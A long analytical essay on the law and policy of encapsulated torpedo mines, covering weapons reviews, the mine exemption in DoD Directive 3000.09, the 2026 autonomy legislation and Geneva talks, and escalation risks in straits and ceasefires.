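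The San Remo Manual requires a mine to neutralise itself once control over it is lost. "Control" probably means that the mine stays where its owner put it and behaves as set. If it meant being able to send a command, a mine without a receiver would have to neutralise itself as soon as it was in the water. That reading could rule out all weapons that attack without communication, but it would also outlaw most moored and seabed mines, including many that states openly keep, so it cannot be the intended one. An encapsulated torpedo could remain under control in the more plausible sense for months, but not if its mooring broke or its shut-off device failed.

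Since monitoring gives submarines so little protection, the other precautions must provide more. Hague VIII already combines surveillance with two of them, a time limit and a public warning once surveillance ends. If a navy leaves a weapon unwatched and unannounced, the only remaining safeguards are the time limit and the weapon's own selectivity. The 1907 text does not explicitly require that combination to be safe, but it is difficult to say that a navy took "every possible precaution" when it could have given a warning and chose not to.

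## How weapons reviews and autonomy policy treat them

Governments have to look for faults, such as mistaking one navy's submarines for another's, before they buy a weapon that nobody can contact once it is on the seabed. In the United States, an encapsulated torpedo needs a legal review like any other new weapon. It can avoid the more demanding review for autonomous weapons, because the policy that requires that review exempts mines.

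### Article 36 and the American legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article covers naval weapons, even though the protocol's targeting rules mostly exclude fighting at sea, because it is in a different part of the treaty that doesn't have that limit. The review must check the weapon against every rule that binds the state, including Hague VIII if the state is a party to it.

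Article 36 lets each government decide who conducts the review and what evidence is enough. No outside body checks the result, and states are not required to publish it. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular procedure.

The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews as its own policy since 1974. The Navy's senior uniformed lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, is responsible for its reviews. The requirement covers modified weapons as well as new ones. An encapsulated torpedo may combine a torpedo and a mine mechanism that lawyers have already approved separately, but it still needs its own review because the combination can attack in a way that neither part could alone.

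A reviewer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. For an encapsulated torpedo, only the last question is hard to answer. Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its normal, intended use, so a torpedo meant for the waters outside an enemy submarine base could pass even if it would be indiscriminate in a busy strait.

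The reviewer can attach conditions to the approval, such as a limit on how long the weapon stays armed or a ban on using it in certain waters. For a weapon that waits, these conditions may matter more than the approval itself. But they cannot replace a legal check by the staff who plan each minefield, because the reviewer does not know what traffic the weapon will meet.

### What a reviewer would need to know

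To assess discrimination, the reviewer would need separate results for the capsule and the torpedo, since either can pick the wrong vessel. Trials would need to cover more than freighters, because the difficult cases are neutral and friendly submarines, including ones that are damaged, newly built or missing from the signature library. Some trials should use weapons that have spent months in the sea.

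The trial results also limit how long an arming window the reviewer can justify. Suppose neutral and friendly submarines pass at an average rate of *λ* a day, and the weapon attacks a share *f* of them. If the passages are independent, the longest window that keeps the chance of a wrongful attack at or below *ε* is

*T* = −ln(1 − *ε*) / (*λf*)

In one example, such a submarine passes every 30 days on average, and the reviewer will accept a 5 per cent chance of attacking one during the window. If the weapon has ignored the submarine in all 59 trials, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that *f* is no higher than 5 per cent. That supports a window of about 31 days. A six-month window would require about 350 trials without an error.

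Few navies could arrange for real submarines to make 350 passages different enough to count as independent tests. Engineers would probably rely on recordings and simulations, and the reviewer would have to decide how far to trust them. The reviewer would also have to estimate *λ*, although neutral navies do not publish where their submarines go. A commander who needs six months could therefore be asking for more than the evidence supports, even if the weapon is very good.

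To check how the weapon shuts off, a reviewer would ask what ends the arming window, how often that mechanism fails, and whether the weapon stays armed when it does. The reviewer would also ask what happens if the mooring breaks, and whether the torpedo becomes harmless after a miss, as Hague VIII requires. If the weapon has no receiver, the Navy should have to explain why it left one out.

After a weapon is approved, technicians can load a new signature library that may direct it at another country's submarines, without changing the weapon's appearance. The review of the old library provides little evidence about the new one. The word "modification" could cover such a change, or it could be read as covering only changes to the hardware.

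### No known public review

No legal review of an encapsulated torpedo appears to be public. One probably exists for CAPTOR, because the Pentagon has required such reviews since 1974 and production of the mine began in 1978. Hammerhead should have had at least a preliminary review by now, although the Navy's published description does not mention one.

The Pentagon is also reluctant to discuss its separate reviews of autonomous weapons. A spokesperson told the news site DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on that process "with regard to any particular weapon system" (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Governments have good reasons to keep a weapon's targeting logic secret, but they could publish the conditions of an approval, such as the longest permitted arming window, without revealing how the sensors work.

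### A definition that fits CAPTOR

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". CAPTOR met this definition because people activated it by laying it, and it then identified a submarine and released a torpedo without anyone's involvement.

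The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a particular group, such as a certain enemy flotilla, but a general class or type of target does not count. A navy that sets a capsule to attack one class of submarine has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

The same torpedo can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is launched. When a submarine crew finds an enemy and fires a homing torpedo at it, the torpedo is semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only that enemy. When a capsule releases the torpedo, no operator has selected a target. The directive normally requires a senior review when an existing weapon is made autonomous, and putting a torpedo in a capsule that has its own target detection device appears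 to do that.

However, the directive lists what it does not apply to, and one entry is simply "Mines". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained this exemption. The Navy classes Hammerhead as a moored influence mine, so the exemption presumably covers it.

The directive leaves some room for argument because it does not define "mine" and expressly covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", which is a fair description of a homing torpedo. An encapsulated torpedo is therefore a covered weapon inside an exempt mine. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ends when the capsule opens, but a review would be useless by then. The Navy's classification is the more natural reading, and officials are likely to apply it.

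The 2023 directive gives no reason for exempting mines. The drafters may have thought that mines already had enough rules, or they may have been thinking of simpler mines. The exemption makes sense for a contact mine, which has no targeting software to test, but much less for a weapon that classifies vessels and sends a torpedo after them.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, draws a similar distinction in his book *Army of None* (2018). He treats encapsulated torpedoes as closer to autonomous weapons than ordinary mines are, because they can pursue a target over a much wider area. He later published an annotated guide to the revised directive in *Noteworthy* (Scharre 2023).

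### What the exemption removes

Without the exemption, an encapsulated torpedo would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. The table compares some of what they must verify with what a weapon that receives no messages could provide.

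| What the officials must verify | A weapon that receives no messages |
|---|---|
| It completes attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | A timer can stop it, but it cannot ask anyone |
| Its targeting logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Depends on trial results and the choice of site |
| Operators can see its status and switch its functions on and off | Only before laying |
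| Someone monitors changes in its surroundings that could cause failures | Feasible for surface traffic, but very hard for submarines |
| Technicians can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour | Only in storage, or after someone recovers it |
| Lawyers have reviewed it | Required in any case |

The requirement on time and area could be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as an engagement. If an engagement is only the torpedo's run, the weapon passes easily, because the run lasts minutes. If it includes the wait, the officials would have to decide whether an attack after five months still matches what the commander intended. The directive does not settle this, probably because it was written without weapons that wait in mind.

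The directive would not necessarily stop the Navy from buying the weapon. It mainly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", not to the lowest level possible. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. But the officials reviewing the weapon would have to consider the missing communication link explicitly, and could make approval depend on a receiver or a shorter arming window.

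The exemption does not affect the legal review. The directive requires one for the weapons it covers, but it relies on two other Pentagon directives, on the law of war and on buying weapons, which also apply to mines. A weapon could easily pass the legal review and fail the senior officials' review, or the reverse, because lawyers decide whether people could use it lawfully, while the officials decide whether commanders would have enough control over it and whether the tests were good enough.

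Exempt weapons are also not covered by some reporting to Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Mines need no waiver because the directive does not apply to them, so Congress would receive no such notice about them.

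Human Rights Watch (2023) found other gaps in the directive and asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. It pointed out that the policy does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency. The directive would not have covered the 1984 mining of Nicaragua's ports, both because the CIA ran the operation and because it used mines.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

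On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence in national security. It ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year after that. It is not clear whether the department met the deadline, or whether the exemption for mines survived.

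The memorandum does not mention mines, and its aims could lead to either result. It attributes the slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, so a new review for weapons that had never needed one would go against its general direction. But it also requires the AI that the military adopts to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. An encapsulated torpedo that used AI and had no receiver could hardly meet that definition. The Navy has not disclosed whether Hammerhead uses AI.

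Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried about what a quick rewrite of the directive might remove. In a letter to the defence secretary, he credited the directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and "allow for termination" (Gallego, 2026). The directive never applied those requirements to mines, so keeping the old text would not have protected anyone from a badly designed mine.

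Outside experts also proposed changes to the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them without replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that the definitions should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Defining weapons by function in this way would also include a capsule's target detection device, which performs those tasks in a much simpler form.

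### Proposals in Congress

Congress could override the exemption by passing a law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act that would turn the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses.

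The effect on mines depends on which definition Congress adopts. If it copies the existing process and its scope, mines will remain exempt. But the committee drew part of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which uses almost the same definition as the directive but has no exception for mines. As introduced, Kelly's bill would cover an encapsulated torpedo, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester would have to certify that the weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility" before the Navy could field it.

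Two qualifications weaken the bill. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it "when appropriate given system design", and the design rules apply only as far as practicable. The Navy could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a weapon designed to wait in silence. Designers could then avoid the duty by leaving out the receiver, even though the lack of communication makes the weapon risky.

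The bill's rule on keeping records could matter more. It says a weapon should store enough data about its target selection to let people review an attack afterwards, again as far as practicable. A capsule might be able to do this better than most munitions because it doesn't explode. If the Navy recovered it, investigators could find out what its sensors had registered before it released the torpedo. Without that data, the loss of a neutral submarine might never be explained. But an enemy who found the capsule could also learn from the data, so the Navy would have a reason to resist the rule.

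### Warship, torpedo or mine

American policy and much of the international law depend on whether a weapon counts as a mine. In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) considered three existing legal classes for armed uncrewed vessels and similar weapons: warship, torpedo and naval mine. An encapsulated torpedo fits some of these classes better than others.

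A moored capsule is not a warship under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to carry the marks of its nationality, have a commissioned officer in command and have a crew under military discipline. The capsule has no commander or crew and is not a ship in any ordinary sense. The status of an uncrewed submarine that lays the capsule is harder to determine. If the submarine is not a warship, a neutral state might dispute its right to lay mines at all, although the navy that sent it could answer that it is only a tool of the warship or base controlling it.

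Calling the whole device a torpedo is more plausible, because the torpedo does the damage. But the only rule written specifically for torpedoes covers what happens after a miss, so it doesn't address the months before launch. A navy that treated its capsules as torpedoes with a very long delay could claim that it had no duty to record their positions, announce the danger, limit how long they stay live or remove them after the war. Those duties exist because a weapon left in the sea endangers people outside the war, and the danger is the same whether the capsule holds an explosive or a torpedo.

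The weapon best fits the class of naval mine while it waits, and the rule on torpedoes also applies once its capsule opens. Treating it as a mine that becomes a torpedo leaves no stage unregulated and matches how Chatham House classifies mines that release a payload.

If the Pentagon calls Hammerhead a mine to keep it outside Directive 3000.09, the United States cannot credibly call it a torpedo when another government asks for notice of a minefield. By using the exemption, the Navy accepts the duties that apply to mines.

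### Hague VIII as a precedent for human control

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want lethal autonomous weapons regulated or banned, which would go beyond existing law. Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while American policy asks for "appropriate" human judgment. In a 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States explained that appropriate judgment can mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

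On the American view, a commander who chooses the site, arming window and type of target for an encapsulated torpedo has exercised human judgment. Critics can reply that the situation the commander judged may no longer exist when the weapon fires. The disagreement is about how long a human decision counts as control over the result. Few people would object to a homing torpedo that runs for eight minutes after its crew fires it, but the case for human control weakens as the delay grows from minutes to months.

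Human Rights Watch has cited Hague VIII, a 1907 treaty, as a precedent for requiring human control over weapons. The treaty's one-hour limit starts when the person who laid the mine "ceases to control" it. On its face, the treaty bans weapons that act for long without human control.

The rest of the treaty does not support such a broad reading. The one-hour rule covers only unanchored mines, and anchored mines may stay live far longer with nobody controlling them. The delegates therefore knew about weapons that wait and attack on their own, and chose to regulate them instead of banning them. An encapsulated torpedo is moored, so the one-hour rule would not apply to it even if the treaty's rules for mines extend beyond contact mines.

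"Control" also meant something different in 1907. Someone who laid a contact mine could not choose which ship would touch it, even while watching from the deck, so the word must have meant keeping hold of the mine or staying close enough to deal with it, not approving each attack. Opponents of a ban could even cite the treaty in their favor, since it shows that governments have accepted some weapons without human control for more than a century.

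The treaty's drafters included time limits, automatic shut-off, surveillance and warnings because they saw that a weapon becomes more dangerous when the people responsible for it can no longer intervene. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for requiring those measures in an encapsulated torpedo, but a poor one for requiring a person to approve each target.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

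By October 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross had been urging governments for more than four years to agree on a treaty. It wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The treaty would allow others only with limits on what they target, how long and where they operate, and the situations in which people use them. Operators would also have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

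The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition covers mines in principle, and the Red Cross has described them as rudimentary examples. An encapsulated torpedo would do well on some of the Red Cross's tests, because a submarine is nearly always a military object and few civilians travel under water. It would do badly on duration, and a torpedo without a receiver would completely fail the test on intervention. A navy could meet the proposed rules only by adding a reliable remote shut-off, and even that might not be enough, since supervising the weapon requires it to send information back.

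On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the states did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

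The decision leaves open whether the rules will cover naval mines. A 2025 working text described the weapons as able to identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user. An encapsulated torpedo fits that description, and some simpler influence mines arguably do too. Governments with large stocks of mines therefore have reason to seek an exemption like the American one.

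If the new rules excluded mines on the ground that other law covers them, the only treaty left for naval mines would be the one from 1907. The talks take place under the UN convention on conventional weapons, which already has a protocol on mines, but that protocol deals with mines on land and expressly leaves out anti-ship mines at sea. Negotiators could instead exempt only mines that explode where they lie, so that the rules would still cover a capsule that selects a target and fires a torpedo at it.

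## Hidden weapons at straits and submarine routes in a crisis

Navies can go on laying mines while the Geneva talks continue. Strategists disagree about whether hiding weapons in a strait before a war makes that war less likely. No published account describes an encapsulated torpedo playing a part in a crisis, so both sides rely heavily on reasoning. Their evidence comes from ordinary mines, war games about Taiwan and the 2026 fighting around the Strait of Hormuz.

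### The case that they deter

Hartmann argued in 1975 that mines were making limited war obsolete, as nuclear weapons had done to all-out war. If both sides mined each other's waters, neither could move goods by sea. Mines were also cheap, costing perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth as much as the rest of the military.

War on the Rocks' *Delay, Disrupt, Degrade* argues that mines would strengthen Taiwan's "deterrence by denial", convincing an attacker that an invasion would fail. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, an invader would have to clear the mines before landing troops, which would give Taiwan time it needs to mobilise and get help from abroad. 黃's *From Blockade to Deterrence*, in the Taiwanese navy's journal, adds that a government can use smart mines to send a signal, because it can reverse the step by switching them to a safe mode. This would require a remote link that still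 works after months in the sea, which remains unproven.

Two further arguments rest on reasoning alone. A moored weapon cannot strike a city, so it gives an opponent less cause to fear a surprise attack than missiles do. It also leaves the last choice to the opponent, whose submarines are safe as long as they stay away.

Both arguments have limits. Mines can harm cities by stopping merchant ships, as the American campaign did in 1945 when it cut Japan off from imported food. A weapon that attacks only submarines avoids this problem, but submarine crews can stay away from it only if they have been warned and have another route home.

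Secrecy also weakens deterrence, since nobody can be deterred by a weapon they don't suspect. A government can instead announce a minefield, real or not. "You just have to make people believe that you've laid mines," the naval scholar Emma Salisbury said in The Pioneer's *US hunts explosive mines to reopen Strait Of Hormuz*. But no order can end that belief afterwards. The US announced in August 2026 that it had cleared the shipping lanes at Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, counted 37 crossings with American help over two days that month. The strait had averaged about 138 crossings a day in 2025. Missiles and drones were also keeping ships away, so mines explain only part of the drop.

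Iran is the clearest recent test of whether mines deter an attack. It had an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 mines before the war, according to Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026), but the United States and Israel attacked anyway. Those mines were in storage, so the case does not show whether a minefield already in the water would have deterred the attack. Once Iran had laid some mines, they helped to deter merchant captains, who are easier to deter than a government.

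### Pressure to lay them early

A minelayer is easiest to stop before it has finished laying its mines. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Three merchant ships struck as tensions rise in Hormuz strait* (2026) expected American forces to be able to strike most Iranian minelaying vessels, especially those without other traffic to hide in. In August 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy any vessel that tried to lay more mines at Hormuz. A government that expects its minelayers to be attacked has a reason to lay its weapons before the fighting starts.

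Some Chinese writers recommend this. A U.S. Naval Institute article quotes a scholar at China's National Defense University who proposed mining an enemy's main ports and channels from about ten days before a blockade took effect. Asia Times describes an analysis in the Chinese magazine *Shipborne Weapons* that explains how a large uncrewed submarine, the AJX002, could mine ports and sea lanes along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that includes Japan and Taiwan. Each submarine can reportedly carry up to 20 mines and travel up to 1,000 nautical miles. At an assumed six knots, the full distance would take about a week, so leaders would have to send the submarines well before they knew whether there would be a war. Neither source shows that the Chinese government has adopted these plans.

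A simple model shows why the pressure grows as a crisis worsens. Let *p* be the chance of war, *s* the chance that a navy could still lay its barrier after war began, and *V* the value of having the barrier on the first day. Let *d* be the chance that early laying would itself start a war that would not otherwise have happened, and *C* the cost of that war. Laying early pays if

*p*(1 − *s*)*V* > (1 − *p*)*dC*

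Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* is 30 per cent and *d* is 10 per cent. If the chance of war, *p*, is 20 per cent, laying the barrier early is justified only if its benefit is at least 57 per cent of the harm from the extra war. If *p* is 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 21 per cent. Whatever the real values, an opponent who notices the preparations will raise its own estimate of *p* and may decide to lay its own mines early too.

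Faster delivery would reduce the pressure to lay weapons early. Stephen N R (2026), in *US cleared Hormuz mines*, suggests that Iran could use rockets to mine the strait again after the Americans had cleared it. A country that can lay mines by rocket can wait as long as its launchers survive, but it has a reason to use them before the enemy bombs them. Moored capsules containing torpedoes take more time and care to lay, so navies that rely on them would feel more pressure to start early.

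War games support the general worry about escalation but do not isolate the effect of mines. CSIS ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Each simulated 20 weeks, and the blockades ranged from coast guard inspections to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases, according to Defense News (2025). CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large war. The games tested whole blockades, so they cannot show how the result would change if one side had hidden weapons in the water beforehand. Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) is closer to the subject. It reports on a two-day game in November 2025 about American long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. But these drones move and can return, unlike weapons left in place, and the organisers treat the results as a first step.

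### Discovery before a war

Suppose a fishing boat or a survey ship finds a capsule outside a naval base during a crisis. The country that owns the base does not know whether the weapon is live, how many others there are, or whether they are part of an attack planned for the next day. It has to choose quickly between keeping its submarines in port, where they are vulnerable to missiles, and sending them out past weapons it has not found.

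An opponent may see a dormant weapon as the first move of a war, even if the minelayer considers it a precaution. In 2012 Vice Admiral Mark Fox, who commanded American naval forces in the Gulf, said that if Iran mined the Gulf, it would be "an act of war". Truver points out that peacetime mining can be lawful, but in a crisis the opposing commander's beliefs are likely to matter more than a later legal argument.

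Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that countries disclose their deployments of autonomous weapons to make escalation between major powers less likely. Announcing a barrier would reduce the shock if it were discovered and strengthen deterrence, but it might also provoke the protest or search that secrecy was meant to avoid. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons make conflicts easier to start because fewer soldiers are at risk. This is plausible for mines, which can attack without endangering anyone on the side that laid them, but the argument is general and includes no evidence about mines.

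### A strike on a third country's submarine

American, Japanese, Chinese and Taiwanese submarines would probably operate near Taiwan in a crisis, and other countries might send theirs to watch. If a barrier sank a submarine from a country that was staying out of the conflict, that country would have to decide whether to join.

A government that lost a submarine this way might know only that it was overdue. The state that laid the mines could admit responsibility, which would reveal the barrier and might bring demands for compensation or retaliation. It could also stay silent and hope that the loss looked like an accident, but if the truth came out later, the concealment would make the attack look deliberate. Privately warning friendly and neutral governments beforehand would avoid much of this, but one of them might pass the warning on.

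These are inferences, because no such case is known. Collisions and other accidents between rival forces offer some reassurance. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. In most of them, however, each government could at least find out what its own forces had done.

### Doubt about who laid the weapon

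Mines are easy to lay anonymously. A RAND analyst interviewed in chinarussiareport's *Naval mining* says the crew of an apparently civilian ship can push mines overboard when no one is looking. Investigators needed about a year to establish that Libya had mined the Red Sea in 1984, but a government under attack may have to respond within days.

Encapsulated torpedoes should be easier to trace, because few countries can build them and an empty capsule may remain on its mooring. Investigators would still have to find the capsule, possibly in deep water, while other submarines were at risk.

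At Hormuz, there has been doubt about both whether Iran laid mines and whether mines caused tanker explosions. In April 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister denied that Iran was laying mines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). MarineLink's *Four Oil Tankers Struck by Hormuz Explosions* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced their own attacks on tankers earlier in the war but were blaming mines by November. They did so even in several cases where UKMTO reported projectiles.

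A government can use mines to avoid the responsibility it would bear if it attacked with another weapon. A missile strike implies that someone gave an order that day, but the government can blame a mine strike on the ship's choice of route. That makes it harder for the other side to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom.

### Why missile submarines are a separate problem

Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find and destroy in a first strike. Britain normally has only one such submarine on patrol, so losing it could temporarily leave the country with no deterrent at sea. Horowitz and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling's view that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

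A navy might lay a barrier meant only for attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. But missile submarines often leave from the same bases through the same waters. The Soviet Northern Fleet had both kinds. Its older Yankee-class missile submarines had to pass through the GIUK gap to bring their missiles within range of the United States, so a CAPTOR barrier there would have endangered them too. The later Delta class could fire from waters close to home and did not need to cross the gap.

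A target detection device might be able to tell the two kinds apart, but the missile submarines' owner would have no way to check. If a submarine disappeared on its way to patrol, the owner might conclude that the enemy was starting to destroy its nuclear forces.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state takes an escalatory step without meaning to, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose but does not realise that it is crossing an opponent's red line. A capsule that attacked a missile submarine after mistaking it for an attack submarine would cause accidental escalation. A barrier that attacked every hostile submarine, as designed, could cause inadvertent escalation. Horowitz and colleagues also expect countries that fear for their ability to retaliate to accept riskier kinds of automation. Fear of a barrier could therefore make an opponent's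 nuclear forces more dangerous, even if the barrier never sank a submarine.

The main reason to doubt this danger is that submarines are hard to detect at a distance. In February 2009 the British missile submarine Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, and the French navy at first thought its submarine had hit a drifting container. This is strong evidence that modern missile submarines can come very close to each other unnoticed, although it is one event and neither navy has published its sonar recordings. A mine has smaller sensors than a submarine, but it makes almost no noise that would interfere with them.

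Short sensor range protects a submarine far better in the open ocean than in a narrow passage. Suppose ten capsules can each detect a missile submarine within one kilometre. In a strait 50 kilometres wide, they can cover 20 kilometres without overlapping, so a submarine that crosses at a random point has a 40 per cent chance of passing within range, and a 64 per cent chance if it goes out and comes back. Now scatter the same ten capsules over a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres. The expected number of encounters during a patrol is approximately

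2*rvTN* / *A*

where *r* is the detection range, *v* the submarine's speed, *T* the length of the patrol, *N* the number of capsules and *A* the area. At 5 knots for 60 days, this gives about 0.09, or roughly a 9 per cent chance of at least one encounter. Much of the open ocean is also too deep for practical moorings. The figures are invented, and they suggest that the danger is concentrated at straits and outside bases, where every patrol begins and ends.

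Mines also remove one of the protections that missile submarines have against other weapons. As Horowitz and colleagues explain, an attacker normally has to find a submarine and track it long enough to deliver a weapon. A capsule is already in place and needs to detect the submarine only once. Barriers are still poorly suited to a planned first strike, which would have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same time, because they sink submarines one by one as they happen to pass. They are therefore more likely to cause a nuclear crisis by mistake than to make a disarming attack possible.

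A navy could lower this risk by keeping its barriers away from the approaches to missile submarine bases, but attack submarines often use the same bases. It could also use sensors without weapons. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed Atlantic Bastion, a network of ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels to detect submarines in the North Atlantic. Such a network could worry Russia too, but people would receive its reports and could choose not to attack.

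### A ceasefire with live weapons in the strait

In this invented example, Country A has hidden 40 armed encapsulated torpedoes in a strait during a war with Country B. The torpedoes have no receivers, and their timers have 60 days left.

- **Noon.** The two leaders sign a ceasefire that takes effect at 6 pm. Both order their forces to stop.
- **1 pm.** A's naval staff report that the weapons in the strait cannot receive the order. If A tells B where they are, B's submarines can avoid them, but A loses the barrier if the ceasefire fails.
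- **5 pm.** After four hours of argument, A's government agrees to name a broad danger area without giving positions.
- **6 pm.** The ceasefire begins, and ships and aircraft stop firing.
- **7 pm.** B receives the warning and adds it to the next radio broadcast to its submarines, at midnight.
- **10 pm.** One of B's submarines, on its way home and unaware of the ceasefire, passes within range of four capsules. One of them correctly identifies it and releases its torpedo, which sinks it.
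- **Midnight.** B transmits the warning. It does not expect a reply, because submarines on patrol avoid transmitting.
- **Noon the next day.** The submarine misses a scheduled report. B does not know whether it had an accident, hit a weapon laid before the ceasefire or was attacked by a submarine afterwards.
- **6 pm.** A second submarine is due to pass through the strait. B's commanders are asking for permission to attack A's ships.

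Everything in the strait worked as designed, and nobody disobeyed an order. The table shows how other designs would change the risk. It assumes that 2 per cent of timers and 2 per cent of receivers have failed, that each transmission reaches a working receiver 95 per cent of the time, and that both submarines pass within range of four capsules.

| Weapons in the strait | First submarine, 10 pm | Second submarine, 6 pm the next day |
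|---|---|---|
| Armed, with 60 days left and no receiver | Four live weapons | Four live weapons, unless the warning arrives in time |
| Dormant by default, never armed | No live weapons | No live weapons |
| Dormant by default, armed earlier for a week that has five days left | Four live weapons | Four live weapons, unless the warning arrives in time |
| Timers expire at noon the next day | Four live weapons | 8% chance that at least one is live |
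| Armed, with an acoustic order to stop sent at 8 pm and twice more overnight | 25% chance that at least one is live | 8% chance that at least one is live |

Dormancy helps only if the crisis ends before anyone arms the weapons. A short timer protects the second submarine but not the first. Only the acoustic order helps within hours, and only if A already has a transmitter within range.

Sending a ship to transmit the shutdown order could itself provoke a confrontation. On 11 April 2026, during a ceasefire, two American destroyers crossed the Strait of Hormuz at the start of a mission to clear Iranian mines. Axios' *U.S. warships cross Strait of Hormuz for first time* (2026) reports that Iran called the crossing a violation and threatened to attack the destroyers, although an American official denied receiving any such warning. A ceasefire agreement would therefore need to state which vessels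 may enter the strait to shut weapons down.

### Mines and the ceasefires at Hormuz

The real ceasefires of 2026 involved ordinary mines and mostly merchant ships, but they raised some of the same problems. In April, American officials told the New York Times that Iran could neither find all the mines it had laid nor remove them quickly. Ynet, relaying the report, said this could complicate the peace talks about to begin in Pakistan. If the officials were right, the United States was demanding something Iran could not deliver even if it wanted to.

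A US-Iran memorandum in June seemed to give Iran the job of clearing the strait, with traffic to resume within 30 days. Security sources quoted in Oman Observer's *Scouring the Strait of Hormuz for mines could take weeks* (2026) thought clearance might need to continue for 40 to 50 days before many shipping companies and insurers were confident enough to return. The International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines remained in the usual shipping corridor, according to Global Trade's *IMO Estimates 80 Naval Mines Still Threaten Shipping Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The later American count of 11 suggests the estimate may have been far too high. Iran had not published a number or a chart.

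Chatham House saw mine clearance as a chance to build trust, since Iran could show good faith by sharing the mines' positions and settings. It also warned that clearance crews cannot work unless both sides promise not to attack them. The two sides still lacked that trust in late July, when Iran claimed that a tanker had hit a mine during a pause in the fighting.

President Trump had recently threatened to attack infrastructure in Iran for every ship attacked in the strait. The Maritime Executive's *As Diplomacy Picks Up, Iran Claims Mine Strike on Ship* said it was unclear how his administration would respond if the mine had been there since before the pause. American strikes remained on hold that day to give diplomacy time. But a threat to retaliate for every ship would also apply to a ship hit by a weapon that someone laid months earlier and can no longer recall. Governments could agree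 in advance to exchange charts and to investigate an explosion before responding, which would give them some time to find out whether anyone had broken the ceasefire.
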